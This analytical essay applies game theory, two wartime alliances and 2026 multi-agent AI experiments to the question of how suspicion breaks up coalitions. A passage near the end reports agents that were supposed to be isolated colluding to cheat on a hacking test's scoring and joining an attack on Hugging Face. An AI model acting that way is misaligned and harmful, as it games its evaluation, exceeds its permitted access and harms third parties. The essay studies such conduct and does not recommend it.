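Green and Porter's firms know that every alarm is false. Most coalitions can't be so sure, and must estimate how likely a suspect is to be guilty. Suppose that 2% of members cheat in a given round, and that a monitor catches 80% of cheats but wrongly flags 5% of innocent members. In a coalition of 1,000, it would flag 16 of the 20 cheats and 49 of the 980 innocent members, so a flagged member would have about a 25% chance (16/65) of being guilty. Expelling everyone flagged would remove about three innocent members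 for every cheat.

False alarms also become more likely as a coalition grows. With six innocent members, the chance that the monitor flags none of them is 0.95^6, or about 74%, so about 26% of rounds will have at least one false alarm.

How much damage this does depends on the response. The table uses the repeated game from the first section, in which a member gets 3 points a round for cooperating, 1 while cooperation is suspended and 5 for cheating the others, with a 90% chance of another round. It gives each honest member's average total over the whole game in a coalition of six. It also includes a less sensitive monitor, which catches only 60% of cheats but wrongly flags only 1% of innocent members.

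| Response when the monitor flags a member | Monitor that catches 80% and wrongly flags 5% | Monitor that catches 60% and wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None, so everyone cheats | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone stops cooperating for good | 15.9 | 23.1 |
| Everyone stops for the shortest time that deters cheating | 20.1 (5 rounds) | 27.5 (3 rounds) |
| Only the flagged member pays a penalty, just large enough to deter cheating | 28.7 | 29.7 |

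With a perfect monitor, the total would be 30. Permanent punishment loses much of this because the first false alarm ends the coalition, which happens after fewer than four rounds on average with the more sensitive monitor. A five-round suspension deters cheating just as reliably and lets cooperation resume, while a four-round suspension would be too short to deter cheating. Even with five-round suspensions, the coalition would spend more than half its time suspended although nobody had cheated.

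The less sensitive monitor does better in every row except the first, even though it misses twice as many cheats. It still catches enough of them to make cheating not worth the risk, and it produces far fewer false alarms.

The largest improvement comes from punishing only the suspect. The firms in Green and Porter's model can't do this, because they all sell at the same price, so any price cut hurts everyone. An AI coalition might be able to, for example by excluding a suspected developer from shared research until it had cleared itself.

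Graduated punishment, which starts small and grows with repeated offences, makes better use of weak evidence. The more sensitive monitor flags an innocent member twice in a row only 0.25% of the time, but flags a member that cheats in both rounds 64% of the time. If 2% of members are persistent cheats, a member flagged twice in a row has about an 84% chance of being guilty. The coalition could therefore respond to a first flag with a modest penalty and an inspection, and save the severe penalty for a second. The first flag must still bring some penalty, or a member could cheat once and then behave. Green and Porter mention a similar refinement, in which the length of a price war depends on how far the price has fallen below the trigger.

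This only works if the two flags are independent. If a developer keeps buying more chips because it has more customers, the monitor may flag it twice for the same innocent reason, and the second flag will add little evidence.

### What a coalition can't repair

The railways could go back to cooperating because a price war did no lasting damage. They lost some weeks of profit but kept their tracks, and business afterwards was much the same as before. Green and Porter list this kind of stability among the conditions for their model, but AI development lacks it. A developer that falls behind while an agreement is suspended may never catch up, and a project that a rival has sabotaged may be impossible to restore.

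A short punishment can then become permanent. If each five-round suspension in the example had a 50% chance of ending cooperation for good, the average total with the more sensitive monitor would fall from 20.1 to 17.5, most of the way to the 15.9 under permanent punishment. Using suspensions as a routine deterrent makes sense only if a coalition is confident it can recover from them.

The railways could punish cheating after the fact because a few weeks of extra traffic did not give the cheater a decisive advantage. In the example, a round of cheating gains a member 2 points. With the more sensitive monitor, even permanent punishment would deter gains of only up to about 3.1 points, partly because false alarms have already reduced the value of cooperating. If a short period of secret training could produce a decisive lead, no later punishment would be enough, and no punishment can deter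 cheating that goes unnoticed. The coalition would have to stop the cheating before it produced that lead, for instance by inspecting training.

Green and Porter also assume that firms know one another's costs and can work out that nobody has a reason to cheat. In their model, price wars end on schedule because no firm thinks worse of the others than it did before. AI developers don't know one another's aims that well, so an alarm may leave distrust that outlasts the punishment.

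A more sensitive monitor may also cause members to leave before any punishment has begun. In the six-member stag hunt in the first section, where a member loses 10 points if it is let down, it needs to be at least 65% sure that all five of the others will cooperate. Suppose it treats the monitor's findings as its only evidence and assumes that every innocent member will cooperate. After the more sensitive monitor has flagged one of the others, it can still be 74% sure, so it should stay. After two flags in the same round, it can be only 56% sure and should withdraw. If all the members are innocent, any given member will face this situation in about 2% of rounds.

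## Two wartime alliances under suspicion: the Balkan League and the Allies of 1945

Suspicion ought to do more damage in a wartime alliance than in a cartel, because an army whose ally makes a private deal with the enemy may lose the war, while a railway that lost traffic to a cheating rival was short of a few weeks' revenue. Two alliances came under this strain as they were winning, with opposite results. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro formed the Balkan League in 1912 to fight the Ottoman Empire, and it ended in June 1913 when Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece. In April 1945 Stalin accused the United States and Britain of making a secret deal with Germany, but the three kept fighting together until Germany surrendered five weeks later.

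### What allies fear, and how an enemy can use it

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, applied the security dilemma to relations between allies. A state has to decide how firmly to back an ally in a dispute with another state. If it holds back, the ally may look for other partners and leave the state without help when it needs it, a risk called abandonment. If it backs the ally fully, the ally may grow reckless and pull it into a war it has no stake in, which Snyder calls entrapment. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other.

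Either fear can lead an ally to withdraw as a precaution. In a 2026 article that builds on Snyder, Rubin argues that a state may, as a last resort, justifiably break its promise to defend an ally when it has good reason to think that the ally will very probably drag it into a war soon and it can't make that less likely in some other way.

An enemy may try to make such fears worse. Political scientists call any policy of preventing or dividing a hostile coalition a wedge strategy. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, studied concessions, in which the divider offers one member something valuable so that it stands aside, as Germany did with the Soviet Union in 1939. Izumikawa agrees that dividers usually prefer rewards but argues that they turn to threats when they see a grave danger to themselves. An offer to one ally can also work by feeding suspicion, and it may do so even if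 that ally turns it down. It is enough for the others to hear of a meeting and be unable to find out what happened there.

### The treaty that the Balkan allies signed

Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece all wanted Macedonia, which the Ottomans still ruled. The Carnegie Endowment's 1914 *Report of the Balkan Commission* traces the rivalry back more than forty years. Serbian nationalists had one school in Macedonia in 1865 and 42 by 1868, and the Bulgarian press soon objected that the teachers were spreading propaganda. When Bulgarians set up their own national church in the 1870s, Serbia sided with Greece against it, and in 1913 the two states fought Bulgaria together.

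Suspicion nearly kept the Balkan League from forming. *The Formation of the Balkan Alliance of 1912* (Anderson and Hershey 1918) reports that the Greek prime minister proposed a defensive understanding to Bulgaria in April 1911. His Bulgarian counterpart did not reply, partly because he suspected that Greece was about to fight Turkey over Crete and feared entrapment, or being drawn into an ally's war. Serbia and Montenegro suspected each other of plotting against each other's ruling families, and Bulgarian officials had to broker their agreement. Greece and Bulgaria signed a treaty in May 1912 but left territory out of it, because both wanted the port of Salonica and there was no time to argue about it.

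Serbia and Bulgaria were more thorough, and tried to address both of Snyder's fears in their *Treaty of Friendship and Alliance*, signed on 13 March 1912 (29 February in the calendar they then used). To prevent abandonment, they promised to make peace only jointly, and a later military convention barred either from agreeing to an armistice of more than 24 hours without the other's consent. To limit entrapment, they agreed to ask Russia to decide if only one of them wanted to attack Turkey. If Russia gave no opinion, that country could attack alone at its own risk. The other then had to mobilize and stay friendly, but had to fight only if a third state entered the war on Turkey's side.

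A secret appendix dealt with Macedonia. If the two governments could not make it a self-governing province, Serbia would claim nothing beyond a line running south-west from the old Bulgarian border to Lake Ohrid. Russia's Tsar would settle the frontier on the Serbian side of that line. Russia would also have the final word on any dispute about the treaty once either party declared that direct talks had failed. The allies also provided for some mutual monitoring. Each would keep a representative at the other's military headquarters, and their general staffs would share intelligence on neighbouring armies.

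### How much of the League's collapse was suspicion

The war upset the bargain. Richard Hall, in 1914-1918-online's *Balkan Wars 1912-1913* (2014), writes that Bulgaria faced most of the Ottoman army in Thrace, in the east, while Serbia occupied most of Macedonia. Austria-Hungary then kept Serbia from taking the Adriatic port it wanted in northern Albania, so Serbia tried to keep more of Macedonia as compensation.

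Serbia and Bulgaria both based their claims on the text they had signed. *The Reconstruction of South-Eastern Europe*, a book that puts the Serbian case, argues that Serbia deserved a larger share of the land because it had taken over part of Bulgaria's military duty in Macedonia and had sent help to the siege of Adrianople. Bulgaria answered that the division of land had nothing to do with who had fought where. The military plans could support either argument, since they assigned three Bulgarian divisions to the Macedonian front but allowed commanders to move troops to Thrace if they were not needed in Macedonia.

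The dispute was open. Serbia demanded a revision of the treaty and refused to withdraw its troops from land the treaty had assigned to Bulgaria. Hall describes how the dispute escalated from diplomatic notes to shooting through the spring of 1913, and calls Russia's attempts at mediation "feeble and fruitless".

On 5 May 1913, while the League was still formally at war with the Ottomans, Greek and Serbian representatives in Athens signed a *Secret Protocol Between Greece And Serbia*. The two countries promised to conclude an alliance within twenty days and to support each other's claims, with new borders based mainly on which army held the ground. Serbia's border with Bulgaria would follow the Vardar and Bregalnica rivers, well to the south-east of the line Serbia had accepted a year earlier. If Bulgaria objected and no friendly settlement was possible, the two could jointly propose mediation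 or arbitration. If Bulgaria refused and turned to threats or force, they would fight it together and make peace only jointly. They signed the alliance on 1 June, two days after the League and the Ottomans had signed a peace treaty in London.

The protocol can be read as a precaution, since the duty to fight Bulgaria applied only if Bulgaria refused arbitration and turned to threats or force. It was also a covert defection, because in it Serbia agreed to take land that it had promised not to claim. Because the protocol was secret, it could not deter Bulgaria. Publishing it might not have prevented the war either. On the night of 29–30 June, Bulgarian troops attacked Greek and Serbian positions together, so whoever planned the attack was not counting on Greece to stay out.

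According to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial Second Balkan War Begins*, a popular history, Bulgaria's monarch, Ferdinand, launched that attack without telling even his prime minister, Stoyan Danev, who was about to leave for St Petersburg to take part in Russia's mediation. On 1 July Danev ordered the army's commander, Mikhail Savov, to stop. Savov obeyed, and two days later Ferdinand dismissed him for disobedience while parliament dismissed him for having attacked. An observer who correctly judged that Danev wanted a peaceful settlement, and so expected Bulgaria not to attack, would have been wrong.

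Romania and the Ottoman Empire then invaded Bulgaria as well. Bulgaria lost most of Macedonia to Greece and Serbia under the Treaty of Bucharest, signed on 10 August.

Dymarski (2014), a study of Serbian and Bulgarian diplomacy, reports that the two countries remained deeply distrustful after signing their treaty, and that Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece each meant to take as much of Macedonia as possible, whatever they had signed. If this is right, the members really were hostile, and more information about one another's intentions would have confirmed their fears. Serbian troops were in plain view on the disputed land, so Bulgaria would have learned nothing new from better monitoring. The case is therefore poor evidence that suspicion alone can split a coalition. Fear may have sped up the collapse by pushing Greece and Serbia together, and perhaps by making Ferdinand unwilling to wait, but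 the quarrel over territory was enough to explain it.

The League does show how an outsider can divide allies without deceiving them. Austria-Hungary kept Serbia from the Adriatic, which made Serbia's share under the 1912 treaty worth less and gave Serbia a reason to break the terms. Hall attributes the policy to Vienna's determination to stop Serbian power from growing, not to a plan to set the allies against one another. Baliga and Sjöström's provoking extremist, by contrast, causes conflict only by changing what each side expects the other to do.

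### The Bern incident

In late February 1945, as Feis relates in *Churchill Roosevelt Stalin*, an Italian industrialist approached the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, in Switzerland on behalf of German officials in Italy. The most important of them was Karl Wolff, an SS general. Allen Dulles, who ran the agency's Bern office, began secret talks about the surrender of German forces in Italy. The Western Allies informed Moscow. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked that Soviet officers take part, and when the Western Allies refused to have them in Switzerland, he demanded that the talks stop.

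Roosevelt and Stalin then exchanged six messages on the subject in two weeks. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Operation Sunrise Crossword* reprints them from a 1957 Soviet edition. On 25 March Roosevelt wrote that the Bern meetings were only meant to arrange contact, that Soviet officers would be welcome at any discussion of terms at Allied headquarters in Caserta, and that delay would cost American lives. Stalin replied on 29 March that the Germans had already used the talks to move three divisions from Italy to the Soviet front. He argued that the Germans in Italy were not surrounded, so if they were offering to surrender they must have a larger political aim.

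Roosevelt answered that only two of the three divisions had gone east, and that the last had begun to move around 25 February, before anyone had heard of a possible surrender. He added that the Allied offensive in Italy had paused because troops had left for France, and that it would resume around 10 April with 17 dependable divisions against 24 German ones. On 3 April Stalin made his accusation outright. He wrote that his military colleagues were sure the Allies had promised the Germans easier terms, and that in return Field Marshal Kesselring, the German commander in the west, would open his front. He found this believable because he could see no other reason to keep Soviet officers out.

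Roosevelt's reply, which reached Stalin on 5 April, expressed "astonishment" and "bitter resentment" toward Stalin's informers. Roosevelt denied that any negotiations had taken place in Bern and suggested that the story came from Germans who wanted to divide the Allies. Two days later Stalin wrote that he had never doubted Roosevelt's integrity, and that the two sides disagreed about what one ally may do without another. But he did not withdraw his evidence, and he pointed out that the Germans were giving up large cities such as Mannheim and Kassel without resistance while fighting hard for an obscure railway station in Czechoslovakia.

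Each man was partly wrong. There was no bargain with Kesselring of the kind Stalin described, and the Germans in Italy eventually surrendered unconditionally. But in their own report on the operation, Dulles and von Gaevernitz (1945) called the talks negotiations and said they had gone on for weeks. Roosevelt's dates were doubtful too, since the agency's memoranda to him about German approaches, which the CIA later published as *Memoranda for President Sunrise*, begin on 9 February. Stalin was right that his allies were talking to an SS general and had excluded him from the talks, though his letters may also show, as Feis thinks, how far suspicion had warped his mind.

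The episode also had the elements of a wedge strategy. Dulles and von Gaevernitz had wondered throughout whether Wolff was sincere or was playing for time and trying to separate the West from Russia. Roosevelt told Stalin that if Wolff's purpose was to cause mistrust, Stalin's own message proved that Wolff had had some success. Whatever Wolff intended, his approach offered the Western Allies a real benefit, and their own decision to accept a meeting without the Soviets made the episode look suspicious.

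### Why one alliance held

| | Balkan League, 1913 | Allies, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Common enemy | Beaten, with a peace treaty signed on 30 May | Collapsing, but still with 147 divisions facing the Soviets, by Stalin's count |
| Pledge against a separate peace | Yes | Yes |
| Contact between governments | Notes, then mediation by Russia | Direct letters between leaders |
| Time | 30 days from the peace treaty to the attack | 35 days from Stalin's accusation to Germany's surrender |

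A pledge against a separate peace can't explain the difference, because both alliances had one. The Allies made theirs in the United Nations Declaration of January 1942. Bulgaria and Serbia kept theirs and signed the peace with the Ottomans together, but it did not cover what they might do to each other afterwards. The pledge was more useful in 1945 because the Allies at least agreed on what would count as breaking it. Roosevelt could defend himself by insisting that any surrender would be unconditional. But the Allies had never settled whether one of them could discuss a local surrender without the others, and Stalin fell back on that point on 7 April.

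The letters probably helped, though they proved nothing. Stalin could not verify Roosevelt's general assurances, and his accusations became more serious after Roosevelt's first two messages. But he could check some of what Roosevelt wrote. Soviet officers invited to Caserta could watch for themselves, and Stalin could see within days whether the offensive in Italy began. Both men also found someone else to blame. Roosevelt could accuse German agents and Soviet informers without calling Stalin a liar, and Stalin could drop the charge of bad faith while keeping his complaint. The Balkan governments also exchanged notes, but they already knew what they disagreed about.

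The time left was about the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference between them. In a repeated game, an approaching end usually makes cooperation harder, because there is less future cooperation to lose. When their war ended, the Balkan allies also had to divide land, which Serbia and Bulgaria had promised to do within three months of peace. For the Allies of 1945, a few more weeks of fighting would finish the job they had allied to do.

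The remaining factor is what each member could gain by leaving the fight against the common enemy. Even if Stalin had been certain that the Western Allies had made a deal, halting his armies or seeking his own deal with a government about to fall would have given up much of a victory that was nearly his. He threatened neither in his letters. Roosevelt had no better reason to stop fighting because Stalin had insulted him. In the stag hunt of the first section, staying out was worth 3 and cooperating alone was worth 0. If cooperating alone had been worth 4, each player would have done best to cooperate even if it was sure the other would not, and the trust threshold would have been zero. The Allies seem to have been close to that position by April 1945. If the same talks had come to light in 1942, when German armies were deep inside the Soviet Union, Stalin would have had much more to fear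 from abandonment and perhaps more reason to seek terms himself.

Entrapment was hardly an issue in 1945 because the three Allies were already fighting the same war, and this made abandonment easier to guard against. In peacetime, reassuring a nervous ally with a firmer promise of support may encourage it to take risks. Letting a Soviet officer attend the talks in Switzerland would not have drawn the United States into a new conflict.

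Stalin proposed that whenever one ally discussed surrender with the Germans, the other should be able to take part. He said this would prevent mutual suspicion and give the enemy "no chance to sow distrust between us." Roosevelt objected that waiting for an ally's consent could waste the opportunity for an early surrender and the lives it would save.

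## AI agents that stop cooperating when told some messages are hidden from them

A 2026 experiment tested a group of AI agents, which are language models that take actions over several steps. When the experimenters told each agent that it could not see some of the group's messages, cooperation almost disappeared, even though no agent was hostile. Stalin was in a similar position when he was excluded from the talks in Bern, which he took as evidence of a secret deal.

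The experiment used the four-player stag hunt of El Mir and colleagues, in which hunting the stag earns 10 points if all four players do it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3. In each round, every agent first broadcasts a single non-binding word, and then all four choose what to hunt. Each condition had 20 games of five rounds. The prompt instructed every agent to maximize its own score.

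The four players were Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. El Mir and colleagues also ran the experiments with two other line-ups. Both included OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one also included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Apart from Claude, all these models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

### The same limits, announced and unannounced

El Mir and colleagues limited who could read whose messages in two ways. In a ring, each agent reads its two neighbours' messages but not the fourth player's. In a star, one central agent reads everyone's messages, and the other three read only the central agent's. Some groups were told about these limits, while others got the same filtered messages with no sign that anything was missing.

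| Who can read what | Informed groups: rounds in which all four cooperated | Informed groups: individual choices to cooperate | Uninformed groups: rounds in which all four cooperated | Uninformed groups: individual choices to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everything | 70% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 24% | 80% | 88% |

Agents in the uninformed rings missed as many words as agents in the informed rings but cooperated in every round, so missing words alone can't explain the collapse of cooperation.

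El Mir and colleagues think the agents became wary of players they couldn't hear. In their account, an agent that learns of such a player wonders what it intends and decides that hunting the stag is too risky, while an agent that doesn't know about the player takes the friendly messages it receives at face value. The abstract presents this explanation as established, but the body of the paper calls it a conjecture, and all the agent reasoning quoted there comes from other conditions.

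If the explanation is right, the fear could also spread around the ring. An agent that was sure of its two neighbours could sensibly cooperate even if it thought the fourth player had only a 30% chance of cooperating. But each neighbour also has a player it can't hear, and may withdraw for that reason. Once the agent doubts all three players, it needs to give each of them at least a 67% chance of cooperating.

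The models reacted differently to the notice. In the informed rings, Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but Mixtral only 7% and DeepSeek 8%. Because a stag hunt succeeded only if all four agents joined, Mixtral and DeepSeek were enough to end cooperation, and Llama and Qwen lost points by continuing to hunt stag. Agents in the uninformed rings averaged 10 points a round, while those in the informed rings averaged 2.4, less than the 3 they could have earned by always hunting hare.

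The two sets of groups also differed in ways other than the notice. The uninformed agents' instructions mentioned only "a group of players" and left out the number, because an agent that knew there were four players and read only three words could work out that one was missing. The uninformed agents also couldn't see the past choices of players outside their view. The informed agents had an extra instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question might provoke suspicion even without the notice.

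The conditions in which every agent could read every word help separate these effects. Groups told the number of players, but given no notice about who could read what, cooperated fully in 77% of rounds. Leaving out the number raised this to 100%, so knowing it probably does make agents more cautious, although 20 games is a small sample. Groups told both the number and that they could read everything cooperated in 70% of rounds. The informed rings also knew the number but cooperated in only 5%, so most of the collapse must have come from either the news that some words were hidden or the question that came with it. El Mir and colleagues did not test these two separately.

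### Withdrawal in the first round

The informed agents had been given a reason to worry, but GPT-4o sometimes withdrew without one. In some games, El Mir and colleagues replaced one player with a hostile program that always broadcast "stag" and hunted hare. The other players could not know this in the first round, but GPT-4o still hunted hare in that round in 8 of the 13 games it played as an ordinary member of one line-up, and in 4 of 14 in another. None of the models in the original line-up did this.

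El Mir and colleagues quote GPT-4o's reasoning from one of these games. All the players had broadcast the word "stag", but with different capitalization, and GPT-4o reasoned that this might indicate uncertainty or poor coordination. It had no record of past choices to rely on, and it reasoned that at least one player might hunt hare to be sure of the 3 points, so it hunted hare too.

This is a nearly pure case of precautionary withdrawal. GPT-4o did not accuse anyone of being hostile. Its concern was that another player might be as cautious as itself, much like the peaceable players in Baliga and Sjöström's arming game. It even treated capital letters as grounds for doubt. The group did include a hostile agent, but that agent's message looked as friendly as the others, so GPT-4o was right to withdraw only by luck.

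Models' written reasons may not be what produces their choices. The reasons contradicted the choices in only 29 of 12,600 cases across all the experiments, but this consistency doesn't show that the reasons caused the choices. GPT-4o's caution also varied with the group it was in. In groups of four, it permanently stopped cooperating in all 27 of its games with a hostile agent, including those in which it had never cooperated. In groups of five and six, it did so in 10 of 27.

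### Warning agents of hostile members who do not exist

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave agents a more direct reason for suspicion. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 within 50 rounds. Each agent began with a random number, and every round it proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop. The group succeeded if everyone then held the same number and at least one agent had started with it. No agent had a stake in which number won.

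In one version, the prompt warned the agents that some of the others might be malicious, although none were. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, reached valid agreement in 59% of runs with the warning and 75% without it. It also took about half as long without the warning.

Berdoz and colleagues describe their comparison as one between prompts with and without a warning, but the prompt without the warning also assured the agents that everyone was honest and urged them to trust one another. The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and the result for a neutral prompt might have fallen anywhere between the two. The warned agents also had a harder task, because they had to vote on whether the honest agents agreed without knowing which agents were honest. A single dissenter could be an honest agent, which was a reason to continue, or a saboteur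 they should ignore.

Suspicion could not make withdrawal worthwhile in this game, because no agent lost anything by cooperating with a hostile one. Most groups that failed ran out of time, and many would have failed without any warning. Across both models and all group sizes, only 42% of runs with no hostile agents ended in valid agreement, and the rate for the smaller model was 16%. The results suggest that a false warning can slow a group down and sometimes stop it from finishing, but they don't show that a warning alone can split a group that would otherwise work well.

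### Compared with a real hostile agent

El Mir and colleagues programmed one agent to be hostile, which shows what suspicion does when it is justified. The table gives the share of the other agents that hunted the stag in each round. In these games, every agent could read all the messages. In one condition, the hostile agent hunted hare in only about half of the rounds.

| Hostile agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
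|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| One, always | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

With one hostile agent that always hunted hare, the others hunted the stag 50% of the time over the whole game. In the informed rings, where nobody was hostile, agents hunted the stag 35% of the time, and in the informed stars 24%. A real betrayal therefore did less harm on average than the news that some messages were hidden. Much of the difference arose because the betrayed agents trusted everyone in the first round. From the second round on, they hunted the stag 38% of the time, about as often as agents in the informed rings.

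Adding a real hostile agent to the informed stars changed little when it was not at the centre. The other agents then hunted the stag 28% of the time, compared with 24% when nobody was hostile. With the hostile agent at the centre, the figure fell to 13%.

Giving up on the stag is the right response to an agent that hunts hare every round, because the group can never get the 10 points. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually hunted hare for the rest of the game once they had seen a betrayal, and averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting the stag and averaged 0.45. In one game Qwen was still cooperating in the fifth round, after four betrayals, on the grounds that the repeated friendly words might show growing trust.

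An agent that hunts hare only half the time is a harder problem, because about half of the rounds could still succeed. Groups with no hostile agent cooperated fully in 77% of rounds. If the honest agents had kept that up, about 38% of rounds would have succeeded, but only 12% did. Their withdrawal lost the group about two-thirds of the successes still available. The hostile agent earned 2.64 points a round against the others' 2.37, but it would have earned 3 by hunting hare every time, so it did not gain from the confusion it caused.

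### When three of five are enough

In El Mir and colleagues' game, one doubtful player is enough to ruin the outcome. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied stag hunts with a range of thresholds, concentrating on one in which the hunt succeeds if at least three of five agents hunt the stag. Hunting the stag earns 4 points if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while hunting hare earns 2 either way. Each group consisted of five copies of one of seven models, which included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The agents chose in turn, and each could read what the earlier ones had reported.

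A program corrupted some of the agents by reversing their choices. If a corrupted agent chose stag, the game counted its choice as hare, and the other agents were told it had chosen hare, with an invented reason. The agents did not know how many of them were corrupted, or which ones.

Before the program reversed the corrupted agents' choices, at least three of the five agents chose the stag in 97% of rounds with one agent corrupted and in 78% with four corrupted. After the reversals, the hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds with one agent corrupted but only 12% with four. The reversals themselves caused much of that fall. If all five agents choose the stag and the program reverses three, only two stag hunters remain and the hunt fails, however much the agents trust one another. Honest agents became gradually less willing to cooperate as corruption rose.

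Cooperation looks much steadier here than in El Mir and colleagues' game, but Liu and colleagues' agents had less reason to be suspicious. A corrupted agent's report matched the choice that counted, so no agent saw another announce the stag and then hunt hare. The prompt asked every agent to help the group, though it also told them to consider whether they trusted the others. Liu and colleagues also had no five-agent groups without corruption for comparison, so the size of the honest agents' reaction is uncertain.

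The agents responded to one another's reports. Those that had seen only stag reports were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag than those that had seen only hare reports. A simple rule predicted 83% to 85% of the honest agents' choices. Under this rule, an agent estimates from the reports how likely the others are to hunt the stag, and joins them if that chance passes the trust threshold. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, followed the rule only 62% of the time.

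The trust threshold is much lower when a group can spare some of its members, as in the first section's example. The next table gives the lowest chance of cooperating that an agent must assign to each of the others whose choice is in doubt. It uses Liu and colleagues' payoffs and assumes that the agents decide independently.

| What the agent believes | All five must cooperate | Three of five are enough |
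|---|---|---|
| All four others are in doubt | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| One other will certainly defect | Never worth it | 0.50 |
| Two others will certainly defect | Never worth it | 0.71 |

If a hunt needs only three of five agents, an agent that is certain one member is hostile can still cooperate, as long as it thinks each of the other three has at least an even chance of cooperating. In Liu and colleagues' tests of five-agent groups with two corrupted members, six of the seven models averaged between 3.2 and 3.5 points a round, compared with 2 for always hunting hare. These averages cover several thresholds, not only three of five.

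Honest agents also lose points under a majority rule when they hunt stag too persistently. In the three-of-five game, they averaged 1.7 points a round with three corrupted agents and 1.4 with four, less than they would have scored by hunting hare every time.

The agents must also be able to follow a tolerant rule. Computer scientists have long known procedures that guarantee agreement if fewer than a third of the members are hostile. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), groups of language models often failed to agree even below that limit when guided only by their prompts. Filters from the classical procedures, which didn't require the agents to judge one another's honesty correctly, restored agreement when every agent could receive messages from every other.

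The rule must also suit the task. In Liu and colleagues' stag hunt, three hunters can catch the stag whatever the other two do. A slowdown among four AI developers may not work that way, because one developer that keeps racing could create the danger the others are trying to avoid.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents cooperated without permission. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software, and about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages, mostly about how to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the research non-profit METR, found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging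 messages for at least four hours before the attack soon took part. Some agents were wary of others. One pointed out that anybody could post under another agent's name, and after an accidental impersonation at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages, which let them keep working together. One agent decided not to join the attack because it thought another was uploading malicious datasets, but it seems to have objected to the attack itself rather than feared betrayal. Another, described in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), stalled before agreeing to an experiment that would make it fail its own test. Neither is a clear case of an agent holding back out of distrust, although the investigators relied on AI to read most of the records and may have missed one. These agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate. About 95% of those in the attack were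 copies of the same model, and they shared the goal of fooling the test's scoring system. Many were stuck on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they had little to lose if another agent let them down.

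## AI agents that pay to check their teammates

The agents in the stag hunts could cooperate or withdraw, but they had no way to find out whether a teammate deserved their trust. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) let agents pay a coin to check a teammate's work. Relying on a wrong answer could be fatal, and so could waiting too long. Chen used the number of checks an agent bought as a measure of its trust, because an agent that stops checking accepts the risk that its teammates are wrong.

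### The escape room

Four agents, A, B, C and D, need a four-part password to get out of a room. Each knows only the arithmetic puzzle that gives its own part. A public record lists who endorses an answer to each puzzle but hides the answers themselves. Every agent starts with four coins, and in each round it chooses one action:

- pass
- pay one coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it
- volunteer a password, relying on the hidden answers for any part it has not checked

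A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, a randomly chosen agent dies. Agents that escape score the number of coins they have left, and agents that die score zero.

A, B and C were copies of the model under test, while D followed a script that determined when its answer was wrong. Nobody told A, B and C about D's mistakes, but they could infer one if a volunteer died or if an agent that solved D's puzzle got a different answer. D was unreliable rather than hostile, but its teammates could not tell the difference.

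Some models check often, whoever they work with. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless copy, which reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier ones. The table shows the average total number of checks A, B and C made per game.

| Model | Memoryless copy | With memory, D always right | Change | With memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
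| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | −76% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | −73% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | −58% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | −41% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | −8% | 5.2 |

Four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when teammate D was reliable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking barely changed. Chen's text and appendix are inconsistent on whether the drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant. The samples are small, with five runs for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures.

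Most of the checks that disappeared were on teammates other than D. GPT-5.1's memoryless copy aimed only 7% of its checks at D, because every model began with the first two puzzles and D always held the fourth. The drop therefore measures trust in the whole team, which consisted mostly of copies of the same model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the drop may only reflect familiarity with the game, because Sonnet checked just as little when D had failed in the first game as when D had never failed.

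### After a failure

Chen found that after D's single failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% for its memoryless copy. Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28% at D, compared with 3% for its copy. The two Claude models aimed about a quarter of their checks at D with or without memory. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini singled out D, while the Claude models rechecked the whole team, including members that had made no mistake.

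The pattern is less clear when the same games are compared with those in which D was always right. Multiplying Chen's averages shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 2.1 more checks per game after the failure, but only about a third of the extra checks went to D. The proportion was just under half for Opus and about two-thirds for GPT-5.1, while Sonnet made no extra checks. By this measure, Gemini spread its new suspicion more widely than Opus did.

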